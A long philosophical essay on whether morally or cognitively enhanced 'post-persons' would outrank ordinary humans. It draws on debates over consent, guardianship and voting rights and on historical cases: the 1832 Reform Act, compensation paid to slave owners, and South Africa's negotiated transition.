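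*Possible People* takes the more moderate position that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been no one to be worse off. This seems to me the most sensible view. On this view, Persson is right that the good in post-persons' lives is a reason to create them. But the driver will have a complaint if they are created, and nobody will have one if they are not.

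### Would ordinary persons be better off after all?

Crutchfield thinks the driver would have nothing to complain about. He relies on Peter Singer's principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Human beings are poor at cooperating against distant dangers such as climate change. Morally enhanced post-persons would be better at it, and on Crutchfield's account they would put other people's interests before their own. Like L'Arche's volunteers, they would also help ordinary persons live better lives. He sees no downside for ordinary persons unless the two groups' interests conflict and post-persons put their own first.

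But he also mentions in passing that post-persons might intervene when ordinary persons were mistaken about their own interests, though ordinary persons could otherwise go on pursuing them. Post-persons would probably intervene often with a driver who smokes, gambles and eats badly. They might be right every time, and the driver might live ten years longer, but he would have less say over his own life. Some people would accept that exchange, and others would find it humiliating.

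Alfred Archer points to a different harm in *Moral enhancement and those left behind* (2016). If many people became morally better, the standards for praise and blame would rise, making it harder for the unenhanced to earn praise and easier for them to incur blame. Crutchfield replies that people with very different abilities face different standards, so the driver would earn as much praise as before. He would also be spared the blame, but only because others would expect less of him, as they do of a child. For anyone who wants to be treated as an equal, that could be worse than being blamed.

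The benefits may also not require anyone of higher status. Crutchfield grants that even if nobody could be better than today's moral exemplars, it would still be worth trying to produce a world full of them. Such people would have the same status as the driver, and if they could stop climate change, his loss of protection would bring no additional benefit. Singer's principle would justify creating post-persons only if they could prevent some disaster that very good and clever persons could not.

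Such a disaster might happen, so refusing to create post-persons could carry serious risks too. Douglas points out that a rule against taking any serious risk, whatever the benefits, can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Agar doesn't need so strong a rule, but he does need to compare the danger post-persons would pose with the dangers they might remove, and his article hardly begins to do so.

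### Can a majority agree on everyone's behalf?

Consent can often justify a loss to the person who gives it. If a patient agrees to a risky operation and it goes badly, the surgeon hasn't wronged her. Consent can less easily justify a loss of rank, because that loss can't be confined to those who agree. On Agar's account, the arrival of post-persons would lower the relative status of every ordinary person, including those who had refused.

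Suppose the country of ten million people votes, and 90% choose to create post-persons. A million people will then lose protection they wanted to keep. Majorities can rightly impose many losses, such as higher taxes or a bypass through somebody's farm, and some have conscripted young men to fight. But conscription is easiest to defend when the country is in danger, and a conscript remains his fellow citizens' equal. Few people think a majority could conscript citizens for lethal medical research, however useful the results. If it may not do that directly, it is hard to see how it could acquire the right by first voting to create beings for whose benefit the research would be permissible.

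The vote would carry even less weight if most of the voters expected to become post-persons. That majority would be raising its own status at the expense of the rest, like nine shareholders who issue themselves new shares and dilute the tenth shareholder's holding. Company law often protects small shareholders against this, even though only their money is at stake.

Even those who voted in favour might not have given valid consent. The Nuremberg code requires a subject's consent, but even with consent it forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill, except perhaps when doctors experiment on themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. An ordinary person who agreed to a lower status would be giving up something similar, since post-persons might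 later use him without asking again.

Informed consent would also be difficult if, as Agar holds, ordinary persons can't understand what a higher status rests on. In *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, he compares ordinary persons to mice, which can't grasp why persons outrank mice. A patient can agree to an operation without understanding how the anaesthetic works, but she needs a rough idea of what could happen to her. Ordinary persons couldn't work out what post-persons would be entitled to do to them, because that would depend on reasons they couldn't follow.

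Rakić insists that the decision to create post-persons must be voluntary, because free will is essential to moral agency and a coerced change would diminish the standing of those who underwent it. But he writes of "our decision", which treats humanity as a single person making a choice and leaves out the million who voted no.

### Children and later generations

Rakić also suggests a gradual transition, to give people now alive and their immediate descendants time to prepare. This would spare people old enough to vote but pass the loss on to those too young to vote or not yet born.

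A gradual path to enhancement would depend on children in another way. *Weak transhumanism* defends reaching radical enhancement through a series of steps, each moderate relative to the person's own starting point at age two or later. Each new generation would otherwise have to take all the earlier steps at once, so parents would have to arrange some of them before birth or in early childhood. The people who eventually became post-persons would therefore have undergone part of the change before they could consent to it.

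Parents often make important decisions for their children, and the usual test is whether the decision is good for the child. Enhancement might pass this test, as vaccination does. But accepting a lower status on a child's behalf would fail it unless she got something worthwhile in return. The driver may risk his own protection because he likes the idea of a cleverer world, but it would be wrong for him to risk his daughter's for that reason, just as it would be wrong to volunteer her for an experiment that might kill her.

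His great-granddaughter's position is stranger because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on exactly when people conceive. If the driver's parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Creating post-persons would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed otherwise. If the great-granddaughter has a life worth living, she can't say that the decision to create them made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born.

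There may be exceptions for terrible lives. Smajdor (2014), in *How useful is the concept of the 'harm threshold' in reproductive ethics*, reports Parfit's view that being conceived can harm someone if her suffering is severe enough, an idea that has influenced British policy on fertility treatment. Smajdor rejects this view, using Kant's argument against a famous proof of God's existence to conclude that creating someone can't itself harm or benefit her, however much she suffers. Any objection to creating her must then have some other basis. *Possible People* holds instead that causing a person to exist harms her if the bad in her life outweighs the good. But most ordinary persons in a mixed society would probably have lives worth living, so on either view they couldn't complain that being created had harmed them.

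The non-identity problem is serious for Agar because he lets ordinary persons complain only about the decision to create post-persons, and the great-granddaughter seems unable to make even that complaint. If researchers chose her for a lethal experiment, then on Agar's account nobody would have wronged her or owe her compensation, because the original decision did her no harm.

Agar could say that it is worse if the ordinary persons of the future have bad lives than if different people have better ones, even though no particular person is worse off. Parfit held a similar view. But if Agar counts good and bad in this impersonal way, he can hardly refuse to count the good in post-persons' lives, and Persson's objection then applies again, more strongly.

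He would do better to say that people can wrong someone without making her worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has agreed to buy it as a slave. The child would not otherwise exist, and its life may be worth living, but the couple and the rich man still wrong it. The example is convincing because the child has a right not to be a slave. The great-granddaughter would have an equally good complaint if she still had a right not to die in an experiment. She would still have that right if it depended on her capacities. If it depended on her rank, she would have been born without it, and her complaint would be much weaker than the driver's.

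### Enhancing the willing

Post-persons would outrank the driver whether they were new beings or enhanced citizens, but the difference affects what people may do to prevent them. Nobody suffers if a laboratory decides not to create a new being. If the engineer is already an adult and wants the enhancement, though, a ban takes something from her. Agar's advice to avoid the needs of post-persons by not creating them doesn't quite fit her case, since she already exists. Douglas counts the gain in protection in favour of enhancing existing people, and her gain is harder to dismiss than a merely possible person's.

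A woman who consents to enhancement benefits only if she remains the same person afterwards. Crutchfield has argued elsewhere that moral enhancement can disrupt someone's psychology so much that it changes her identity. If it did, the woman who consented would no longer exist, and the post-person who went home to her family would be a new being. Enhancing people in smaller steps might avoid this, at least for adults who could stop when they liked.

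Her consent would cover only what happened to her. Douglas considers it a plausible liberal principle that society should accept a voluntary practice unless it harms others, and the driver's loss of protection is such a harm. Her choice could also pressure him to become enhanced. He might need enhancement to keep his job, and a government that saw how productive enhanced workers were might make it compulsory, as governments once did with primary school.

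She could reply that he is free to become a post-person too. If the treatment were safe and cost nothing, this would be a much better answer than offering him money, since he could regain the rank he had lost. But he would have to change himself to get back a protection he used to have as he was. Terrill also argues that the chance of enhancement doesn't raise anybody's status, just as an animal wouldn't gain a higher status now because scientists could someday give it a more human mind. The driver would lack his old protection until he accepted enhancement, and he would never regain it if he refused for religious reasons or because he liked being the man he was.

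## Could equal citizenship survive large differences in ability?

If Buchanan is right that enhancement raises nobody's moral status, the driver can refuse it without having a lower moral status than the enhanced. But a being can have full moral status without being allowed to vote, sign a lease or decide where to live. A ten-year-old can't do any of these things, and a court can stop an adult with advanced dementia from doing them. Most people accept this because they think children and some adults can't manage such decisions safely. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would follow if ordinary adults couldn't manage them either.

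### From the farm to the city

Wikler's "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement" (2009) starts from people with mild intellectual disabilities. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, he observes that they may not seem slow to themselves on certain farms but become so when they move to the city. Their minds haven't changed, but the city is full of leases, loans and strangers, and the majority has arranged it to suit itself. Someone who can't cope there may be in real danger, so the authorities supervise her and take away some of her rights to protect her. Humane authorities leave her as much choice as they safely can. On Wikler's account, though, nobody thinks her right to run her own life is strong enough to stop the majority from building cities.

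Legal competence is a threshold, so a brilliant lawyer has no more civil rights than a neighbour who only just manages his affairs, and she can't cancel his foolish purchases. This seems to protect ordinary adults however clever other people become. But how much ability someone needs to manage his affairs depends on how difficult those affairs are, which depends partly on whoever designs the institutions. Wikler asks whether enhanced people would be within their rights to deprive everyone else of rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons, and concludes that they would.

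Suppose that nine million of the country's ten million adults are now enhanced. They replace separate bills for rent, electricity, insurance and tax with a single household contract that changes every night. Each clause affects the others, and every household has until morning to accept the new terms or amend them. An enhanced adult reads the contract in two minutes and saves £3,000 a year. The driver picks what looks like a cheaper electricity tariff and discovers that he has given up his hospital cover. Ordinary adults lose an average of £5,000 a year, and some lose their homes.

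A judge who has seen many such cases decides that the driver can't manage his affairs. She appoints an enhanced guardian to sign for him, and the guardian takes charge of his wages so he can't sign them away. In many American states, a court that puts someone under guardianship can also take away his vote. Everyone involved may be trying to help the driver, but he ends up with roughly the legal position of a child, even though he is as capable as he was when he first voted.

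### Running one's own life

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent ones for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people do the same to ordinary ones. This is a good answer to the view that cleverer people may rule the less clever. It is a weaker answer to the judge, because she says that the driver can't cope, not that he is less clever than she is.

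Her argument would be weaker if competence meant being able to run one's own life rather than to work whatever system the majority had built. The driver can listen to a surgeon, think about what matters to him and decide whether to have an operation. He knows whom he wants to live with. More difficult contracts don't make any of this harder. He is bad at one task, as most people today would be bad at preparing a large company's tax return. People with complicated taxes hire an accountant and keep their vote. They can also dismiss the accountant, which is the important difference from having a guardian.

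Even someone who needs a guardian may not need one for everything. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without sacrificing protection they need. The judge could appoint someone to handle the driver's nightly contract and leave the rest of his life alone. But limited guardianship protects people only if the hard tasks are reasonably separate from the others. The driver's contract covers his home, his health insurance and his taxes, so a guardian with power over it would control much of his life.

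Den Hartogh (2015) explains in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that, on the standard view, even a finding that a person is competent leaves open whether others may ever overrule her decision because it would harm her. Overruling it for that reason is called hard paternalism, and seat-belt laws are a mild example. An enhanced majority could therefore agree that the driver was competent and still forbid him to smoke or ride a motorbike.

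Overcoming Bias uses Wikler's case to ask people who believe their superior minds justify ruling others whether they would let enhanced people rule them. Wikler wonders whether ordinary people object only because they would be the ones ruled, since the shoes "would be on our feet". If it would be wrong to make the driver's world too complicated for him and then put him under guardianship, it may be wrong to treat people with mild intellectual disabilities that way now. Anyone who wants to protect the driver should be willing to accept that conclusion.

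The enhanced might also treat the driver's refusal of enhancement as evidence of incompetence. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy that offers everyone safe and affordable enhancement. Many citizens refuse because they distrust the government and large companies, as some people did with COVID-19 vaccines. Bognar regards this as irrational, but he thinks that treating the refusers as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion. The driver has an even stronger claim to be treated as competent, since he may understand the evidence and simply prefer to stay as he is.

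### Keeping institutions usable

A council that removed the ramps from its buildings could hardly justify ordering wheelchair users to stay at home because the stairs were dangerous. The driver could similarly object that the majority made the contracts too hard for him, so it should provide easier ones before it considers appointing guardians.

Buchanan and Wikler developed this idea with Dan Brock and Norman Daniels in *From Chance to Choice* (2000). They describe a dominant cooperative framework, meaning the shared rules and skills that people need to take a full part in the economy, government and education. People design this framework, and its design helps determine who is disabled. In parts of Martha's Vineyard in the nineteenth century, hereditary deafness was so common that hearing people learned sign language too. Nora Ellen Groce's history of the island, *Everyone Here Spoke Sign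 Language* (1985), describes deaf islanders who worked, married and joined in town affairs much like their neighbours. Because hearing people signed, the same degree of deafness mattered much less there than in Boston.

People whom a framework leaves out have an interest in changing it, while everyone else has what the book calls a "maximizing interest" in the most productive and rewarding scheme they can take part in effectively. The book tentatively suggests first raising as many people as possible to a good enough level of participation, then giving more weight to productivity. Arneson objects in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* that strict priority for people below that level could require enormous spending for tiny improvements, and that no level has special importance. He would compare how much each policy raises or lowers people's well-being, giving extra weight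 to the worse off.

Under the nightly contract, nine million enhanced adults gain £27 billion a year and a million ordinary adults lose £5 billion. If the country could keep the old bills for anyone who wanted them for £2 billion a year, the enhanced would still be £25 billion better off and the ordinary adults would lose nothing. It is hard to think of a decent reason to refuse. But if keeping the old bills cost £20 billion, the enhanced would give up £4 for every £1 they saved an ordinary adult. Paying each ordinary adult £5,000 a year would be much cheaper. That would replace the money the driver loses, but he would still need someone to sign for him. How much the majority should spend therefore depends on how much it matters that he can run his own affairs, which these figures don't measure.

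Arneson prefers to settle such matters one at a time instead of choosing a whole framework. He suggests that severely cognitively disabled people might gain so little from having the vote, and from political debate pitched at their level, that the harm from worse decisions would outweigh the benefit to them. An enhanced majority could make the same calculation about the driver. He would gain more from voting than severely cognitively disabled people would, since he cares about politics and can follow a good deal of it, but the enhanced might find that slowing down their debates for him also did more harm.

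### Permits and votes

Buchanan thought that cognitive enhancement might give some people extra civil and political rights without raising their moral status. According to the reasoning set out in Sparrow's *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), enhanced people would have a legitimate interest in forms of cooperation that only they could manage, and they could succeed only by excluding people who couldn't contribute. If this cooperation produced large benefits, the country would in effect have two classes of citizen, with different rights to take part in its social, economic and possibly political life.

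Ram-Tiktin replies in *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement on Political Privileges* that people may be exclusive in their private lives but not in politics. A philosopher may invite only other philosophers to dinner, and a runner may form a group of athletic friends. But people's basic liberties should not depend on their abilities, and everyone has a right to an equal part in politics, whatever they can contribute.

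Private and political exclusion are harder to separate in an economy than at a dinner. If enhanced traders set food prices over a network that only they could use, they would exclude the driver from a business and also decide what he paid for bread. Even so, some exclusion from important work is compatible with equal citizenship. Railways don't let untrained volunteers operate the signals, but this doesn't make passengers second-class citizens, because they have as much say as signallers over who runs the railway and how. Buchanan's argument supports extra permits for such work. It gives much less support to extra votes, because an untrained signaller can make a railway unworkable, but millions of people with no training in government already vote without having that effect on government.

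### When exclusion looks like incapacity

Sparrow's fear that the enhanced would judge everyone's reasoning by their own standards grew out of Buchanan's cooperative framework. If the enhanced held each other to account only within their own framework, they could come to treat taking part in it as the test of whether someone can reason at all. Suppose enhanced officials settle planning disputes by linking their brains directly. The driver objects to a new road but can't put his objection in that form, so the record contains no argument from him. After thirty years of such records, an official might sincerely conclude that ordinary people don't have reasons for what they want.

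Lawyers have made a similar mistake before. According to William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), the law gave a man born deaf, dumb and blind the same status as an idiot because he was presumed unable to understand anything. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, needed someone to spell words into her hand, and with that help she graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Although she had not been deaf and blind from birth, her education showed how easily people can mistake the lack of a way to communicate for an inability to understand.

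The driver would still have every claim that a person has, but no way to press them with anyone who has the power to act on them. This is another reason to keep public hearings in ordinary language, even if the enhanced find them slow. The hearings would let the driver object to the road and remind the officials that he can.

### Should better people have more power?

In his 2014 paper, Sparrow argues that moral enhancement poses its own threat to political equality. He doubts that drugs or implants could reliably make people more moral, but assumes for the sake of argument that they could. Persson and Julian Savulescu support moral enhancement as a way to reduce the risks of terrorism and disastrous climate change. Sparrow argues that it would have to be compulsory, since the people most likely to become terrorists are among the least likely to volunteer.

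Even a compulsory programme would affect people differently. If the kindest citizens improved a lot and the cruellest didn't improve at all, the gap between them would grow. Scientists who could produce the improvement could presumably also measure it, so the government would know which citizens were morally best. Sparrow doesn't think these citizens would have higher moral status, because better dispositions are unlikely to give them new basic interests. But they might have a strong claim to more power.

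The morally enhanced would have a stronger or weaker claim to more political power depending on what democracy is for. Some theorists see elections mainly as a way for voters to choose between competing elites. On that view, everyone could keep the vote while only the morally enhanced stood for office. Others value democracy because citizens deliberate about public questions. On that view, the morally enhanced might deserve more influence if they were better at spotting bad arguments and setting aside their own interests.

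A third view is that democracy is good because it tends to reach the right answer. Suppose voters judge independently, and each ordinary voter has a 51% chance of being right about a referendum. A majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. If each morally enhanced voter has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of 101 of them will almost certainly be right. But a majority of ten million ordinary voters would almost certainly be right too, so replacing them with enhanced voters would barely improve the decision.

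In practice, as Sparrow notes, voters don't judge independently, because they rely on the same few sources of news. A million people who believe the same false report are no more reliable than one. Morally enhanced voters might not judge independently either. If they all received the same treatment and always agreed, 101 of them would be right only 70% of the time, and 10,001 independent ordinary voters would do better. So if the aim is to get right answers, there is reason to want voters who think differently as well as voters who think well.

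Perhaps the morally enhanced would refuse any privileges. Ram-Tiktin thinks they would have to, because accepting political inequality contradicts a basic conviction that any morally enhanced person should hold. Sparrow expects them to accept power reluctantly if it were right for them to govern, as Plato expected of the philosophers who would rule his ideal city. Ram-Tiktin assumes that political equality doesn't depend on ability, which is the point in dispute. Her comparison with the present is more persuasive. People think a judge has a greater moral capacity than a convicted rapist, but the judge has no greater civil rights, and her power to imprison him comes from her job. Sparrow points out that many places do take away convicts' votes, perhaps partly because convicts have shown that others can't trust them. But convicts lose their votes because of something they did, not because they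 scored low on a test of character.

Equal votes may also help keep the peace, since people without them have more reason to revolt. Sparrow accepts this but thinks government by better people might be even more stable, a claim nobody can settle in advance.

Sparrow's most practical worry applies even if moral enhancement doesn't work. People who had spent a fortune on it would want to believe that it had worked, much as astronomers kept seeing canals on Mars for years because they expected to see them. Since citizens disagree about what is moral, a false claim that somebody had become more moral would be hard to disprove. Dictators already say that only they can be trusted to rule in the nation's interest, and a bogus test of morality would help them make that claim.

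*Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues) argues that enhancement could help democracy by strengthening qualities that make people good citizens, such as tolerance and a willingness to discuss politics with opponents. That would be welcome if enhancement were widespread. The paper also considers the danger that unequal access might produce a politically expert elite who used their skill to serve themselves.

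### Ability and having to obey

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving better-educated people more than one vote. If votes depend on ability, equal voting can last only as long as people's abilities are fairly similar. Another reason to give people a vote is that they must obey the law, and the state will force them to if they refuse. On that basis, becoming cleverer doesn't entitle the engineer to a second vote, because she is no more subject to the law than the driver is. The case would be harder if she could make copies of herself. The driver also has more reason to want a say in the nightly contract the more trouble it causes him.

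But children and tourists also have to obey the law, and they don't vote. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl would give full political rights to all adult members of a society except people passing through and people proved mentally incompetent. He uses ability to set a minimum but not to give anyone extra votes. Wikler's problem then returns, because an enhanced majority could accept Dahl's principle and say that ordinary adults no longer met the minimum.

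If the purpose of a vote is to protect people from bad laws, voters need only a rough idea of how the laws affect them and of which candidate they prefer. Hardly anyone today would qualify if voters also had to understand how to draft a good tax law. The driver knows that he lost his hospital cover because of the nightly contract, and he may know more about what that is like than legislators who have never had trouble reading such a contract. The minimum that voters need to understand would not rise just because other people became cleverer.

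It would also be strange for the majority to raise the minimum by vote. Cabrera (2014), in *Individual rights and the democratic boundary problem*, discusses the paradoxes of deciding democratically who belongs in a democracy, which arise because someone must already have decided who may vote on it. He has geographical boundaries in mind, but a referendum on whether ordinary adults should keep the vote would raise a similar problem. If the driver is fit to vote in that referendum, it is hard to see why he would be unfit to vote in the next one, and if he is excluded from it, the majority has already decided the question.

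Bognar sees no reason why a liberal state couldn't preserve equal civil and political rights despite large genetic differences, as many countries now do despite large differences in health, but he doubts ordinary people could compete for good jobs on equal terms. Relational egalitarians, who think equality is mainly about how citizens treat one another, could reply that the enhanced would gradually turn their advantages into wealth and entrenched power, and dominate everyone else. To prevent this, the state might have to restrict enhancement, which would mean taking sides between citizens who want it and citizens who think it is wrong. Bognar adds that the unenhanced might dominate instead, if politicians learned to exploit their distrust.

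That is easier to imagine while only one citizen in fifty is enhanced. Once nine in ten are, the enhanced citizens can outvote the driver whenever they agree. But if they were evenly split in an election, the million ordinary voters would decide it, and both sides would have reason to offer those voters a contract they could read.

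## What do past transfers of rights and political power show?

When the first enhanced citizens appeared, ordinary people would still have most of the votes and command the police and the army. For a peaceful transition, they would have to give up some of that power or choose not to use it, as Britain's landowners did in 1832, its slave owners did in 1833, and white South Africans did in the 1990s.

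Writers on post-persons have mostly drawn comparisons that do not address how a powerful group agrees to become less powerful. Agar, Douglas and Sparrow draw on relations between people and animals, and Agar also draws on climate change. Slavery comes up mainly as a warning, from Fukuyama and from George Annas, an American health lawyer whom Neiders quotes. Annas wrote in 2002 that "improved" posthumans would see everyone else as fit for slavery or even extermination, and called this prospect "genetic genocide".

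### Who lost by the Reform Act?

Before 1832, Manchester had no member of parliament of its own, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. In many such "rotten boroughs", a patron, usually a large landowner, chose the members. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished 56 boroughs and gave seats to the growing towns and the counties. Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, estimates that it also added about 314,000 voters, raising the share of adult men who could vote from roughly 11% to 18%.

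The patrons received no compensation for their lost boroughs, although such compensation had been proposed and paid before. In 1785 William Pitt proposed a fund of £1 million to buy out small boroughs, and when Ireland's parliament merged with Britain's, the owners of abolished Irish boroughs received £15,000 for each. But landowners as a class did well out of the 1832 reform. They kept their estates, and the number of English county members, whom they could often influence, rose from 82 to 144.

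Some much poorer men lost their votes. Maldon in Essex had over 3,000 voters in 1831 and 716 a year later, because Parliament had excluded most non-residents and men who had gained the vote by marrying a freeman's daughter. Salmon estimates that in the boroughs at least one existing voter lost the vote for every three men who gained it. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) explains that the original bill would have disenfranchised all the poor voters in the boroughs, but ministers later spared those who lived in or near them. In some boroughs this concession covered only existing voters, so a labourer's son might never get the vote that his father could keep for life.

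The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming "to preserve, and not to overthrow", and told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage. Berman writes in *On the Reform Act of 1832* that the reformers meant the Act as a permanent solution, but later parliaments extended the vote further. According to Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing from Within*, the share of men who could vote rose to 33% in 1867 and about 55% in 1884, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to all men and most women. A landowner who had accepted the first reform because he thought it would be the last had no way to prevent these later ones. The first reform may even have made them easier. John Stuart Mill, quoted by The Victorian Web, thought its main benefit was that it "weakened the superstitious feeling against great changes".

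### Did the elite act from fear or from interest?

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites with a monopoly of political power extended the vote to avoid revolution, because the poor would not have believed their promises without it.

In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that can revolt only in some years. Suppose the rich can pay each poor family at most £10 in a dangerous year, and pay nothing in a safe one. A revolution would be worth £5 a year to each family, because the fighting would destroy much of the country's wealth. Suppose also that one year in ten is dangerous. Over twenty years starting with a dangerous one, a family without the vote can expect £10 in the first year and an average of £1 in each later year, or £29 in all. Revolution would bring it £100 over the same period, so the family revolts. If the poor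 have the vote, they can tax the rich every year and each family collects £200 in all, so they have no reason to revolt. The rich extend the vote because they would lose everything in a revolution.

In the model, if eight years in ten were dangerous, a family could expect about £162 from payments alone, and the rich could keep power by paying. So a group that can always revolt may get money instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, got social insurance early and real parliamentary government late.

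The model fits the 1832 Reform Act imperfectly. It treats extending the vote as all or nothing, but the Act left about four men in five without it. The model also predicts that the new voters will tax the rich to benefit the poor, but Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, point out that spending on poor relief fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

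Lizzeri and Persico offer a rival explanation in which most of the elite gains from reform. Suppose a candidate can win a borough of 100 voters with 51 bribes of £20, which cost £1,020. In a town of 5,000 voters he would need 2,501 bribes, costing about £50,000, and promising a sewer would be cheaper. Politicians bribe voters who might change sides, so loyal voters get little from the old system and may prefer to enlarge the electorate and get clean water. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera also reached the streets where voters lived. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, with much of the money going to sewers, water and roads. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may also have played a part.

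Cox and colleagues think the reformers mainly wanted to limit the power of the king and his allies. Taxpayers had long opposed a professional police force because the Crown might use it against them. They became willing to pay for one once they could elect the people who controlled its budget. In 81 boroughs that set up forces in 1836, police accounted for an average of 23% of spending the next year. Sharing power with the middle class therefore also helped the elite control the workers who still had no vote.

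In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the theories on the events of 1831. They counted riots by farm workers within ten kilometres of each English constituency and found that candidates who favoured reform did much better near the riots. Fear seems to have changed how existing voters voted.

It is less clear that fear changed the votes of members of parliament. On 22 March 1831 the Commons passed an early version of the bill by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members voted depending on whether their areas had seen riots, petitions or peaceful meetings, and whether they stood to gain or lose from the new map of seats. Riots in towns had some influence and riots in the countryside had none. Petitions and meetings had more influence than riots, and self-interest also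 mattered. They conclude that the bill would have failed without these influences, but two more votes against it would have defeated it, so even a weak influence could have been decisive.

Basu and colleagues studied how British MPs voted on the franchise from 1830 to 1918. MPs from the most unequal constituencies wanted to enfranchise a smaller share of men than those from the most equal ones, by 10 to 20 percentage points. People seem to share power more readily when they expect to lose less by it. This is discouraging for a mixed society, where the differences between people could be far larger than any in Victorian Britain.

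These studies don't show that the elite had become kinder or fairer. The House of Lords gave way under pressure rather than out of conviction. It had blocked reform until Grey asked the king to appoint enough new peers to outvote his opponents. According to UK Parliament, Tory peers then abstained to prevent those appointments.

### Paying the slave owners

In 1833 the reformed Parliament passed an Act to end slavery in most of the British Empire from August 1834. The Act freed about 800,000 people, mainly in the Caribbean. The government paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. The owners received an average of £25 for each enslaved person, a little under half the sale price officials estimated.

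Only enslaved children under six became free at once. Everyone else became an "apprentice", who had to work for the former owner without pay for up to 45 hours a week. The apprenticeship was to last six years for field workers and four for others. Apprentices could buy out their remaining time, so some paid owners for their freedom after the government had already compensated those owners.

Apprentices protested from the first day, and campaigners in Britain published accounts of magistrates who sent apprentices to be flogged or put on the treadmill. Colonial assemblies ended the system for everyone in August 1838, two years earlier than planned for field workers. The owners lost those two years of labour but kept their compensation. Cash had protected them better against later changes in policy than a right to future labour.

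British abolition was peaceful mainly in that the owners didn't rebel. Tens of thousands of enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica in the winter of 1831, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 of them. The revolt helped persuade people in Britain that slavery could not last.

Slave owners had a legal right to the people they held but no moral claim to them, so Parliament did not violate any moral entitlement by freeing those people. Some owners had a more defensible argument for compensation. A widow in Bath might have inherited an income from a Jamaican estate she had never seen, under laws that Parliament had upheld for generations. Perhaps a state owes something to people who have arranged their lives around its laws, even bad ones. But the state owed far more to the enslaved people whose labour had produced her income, and Parliament compensated only the owners.

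Britain's payment to slave owners is easier to defend as a ransom than as a debt. If a kidnapper will release a child only for money, her parents may be right to pay, though he has no right to the money. Without compensation, the abolition bill might have taken years longer to pass, and 800,000 people would have spent those years in slavery. But this doesn't explain why the government couldn't also have paid the people it freed.

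Post-persons might compare ordinary persons to the slave owners, who clung to privileges the law should never have given them, and for some privileges the comparison would be fair. If ordinary persons used their early majority to stop post-persons from voting, or to make them work without pay, they would have no moral claim to compensation when those laws ended. But unlike the right the owners claimed over other people, the driver's right to refuse a lethal experiment is a right over his own body. He is in the position of the people they enslaved, whether or not the law recognizes his right.

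On Agar's view, the driver's moral right to refuse might lapse when post-persons arrived, but the law could continue to protect him for decades. Post-persons would see that law much as abolitionists saw a bill of sale for a slave, while the driver would see its repeal as permission to kill him. Parliament could buy out slave owners' legal rights without agreement about their moral rights, because even an owner who thought slavery was just could accept compensation. It would be much harder to reach a similar bargain with someone who stood to lose his life.

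### South Africa's fixed-term guarantees

In 1990 about one South African in eight was white, and only white voters could choose who controlled the national government. That February, President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, and released its leader Nelson Mandela from prison. Two years later, 69% of white voters approved negotiations for a new constitution. They knew they would lose control of the government and wanted guarantees about their treatment afterwards.

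In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading Communist allied with the ANC, suggested that the ANC offer "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire after a fixed number of years. The interim constitution of 1993 followed much of his advice. Until 1999, any party with 5% of the seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet, and any party with 20% could name a deputy president. Existing civil servants kept their posts and pensions, and the state could not expropriate property without compensation. The parties also agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution would have to follow, and assigned a new Constitutional Court to check that it did.

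The ANC won nearly 63% of the vote in 1994. De Klerk's National Party won 20%, just enough to make him a deputy president. But the ANC could outvote his ministers in the cabinet, and he took his party out of the government in 1996, three years before the guarantee expired. The ANC had kept to the agreement, but the cabinet seats the National Party had bargained for gave it very little control.

The court was more effective. In September 1996 it rejected the first text of the final constitution, partly because parliament could have amended the Bill of Rights too easily. The elected assembly changed the text, and the court approved the new version in December. The majority party obeyed the eleven judges even though it had just won a huge victory. It had accepted the principles before the election, when it needed the other side's cooperation, and it still had good reasons to keep to them. White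 South Africans owned most of the large businesses and held many senior posts in the army and civil service, and the new government could not easily have done without them.

The protection for property has also held so far, though its meaning is still disputed. The final constitution requires "just and equitable" compensation, which may be less than the market price. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the constitution to allow expropriation of land without compensation. It won 204 votes, a majority in parliament but fewer than the 267 it needed. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law that tests the limits of the existing wording by allowing the state to pay nothing in some cases.

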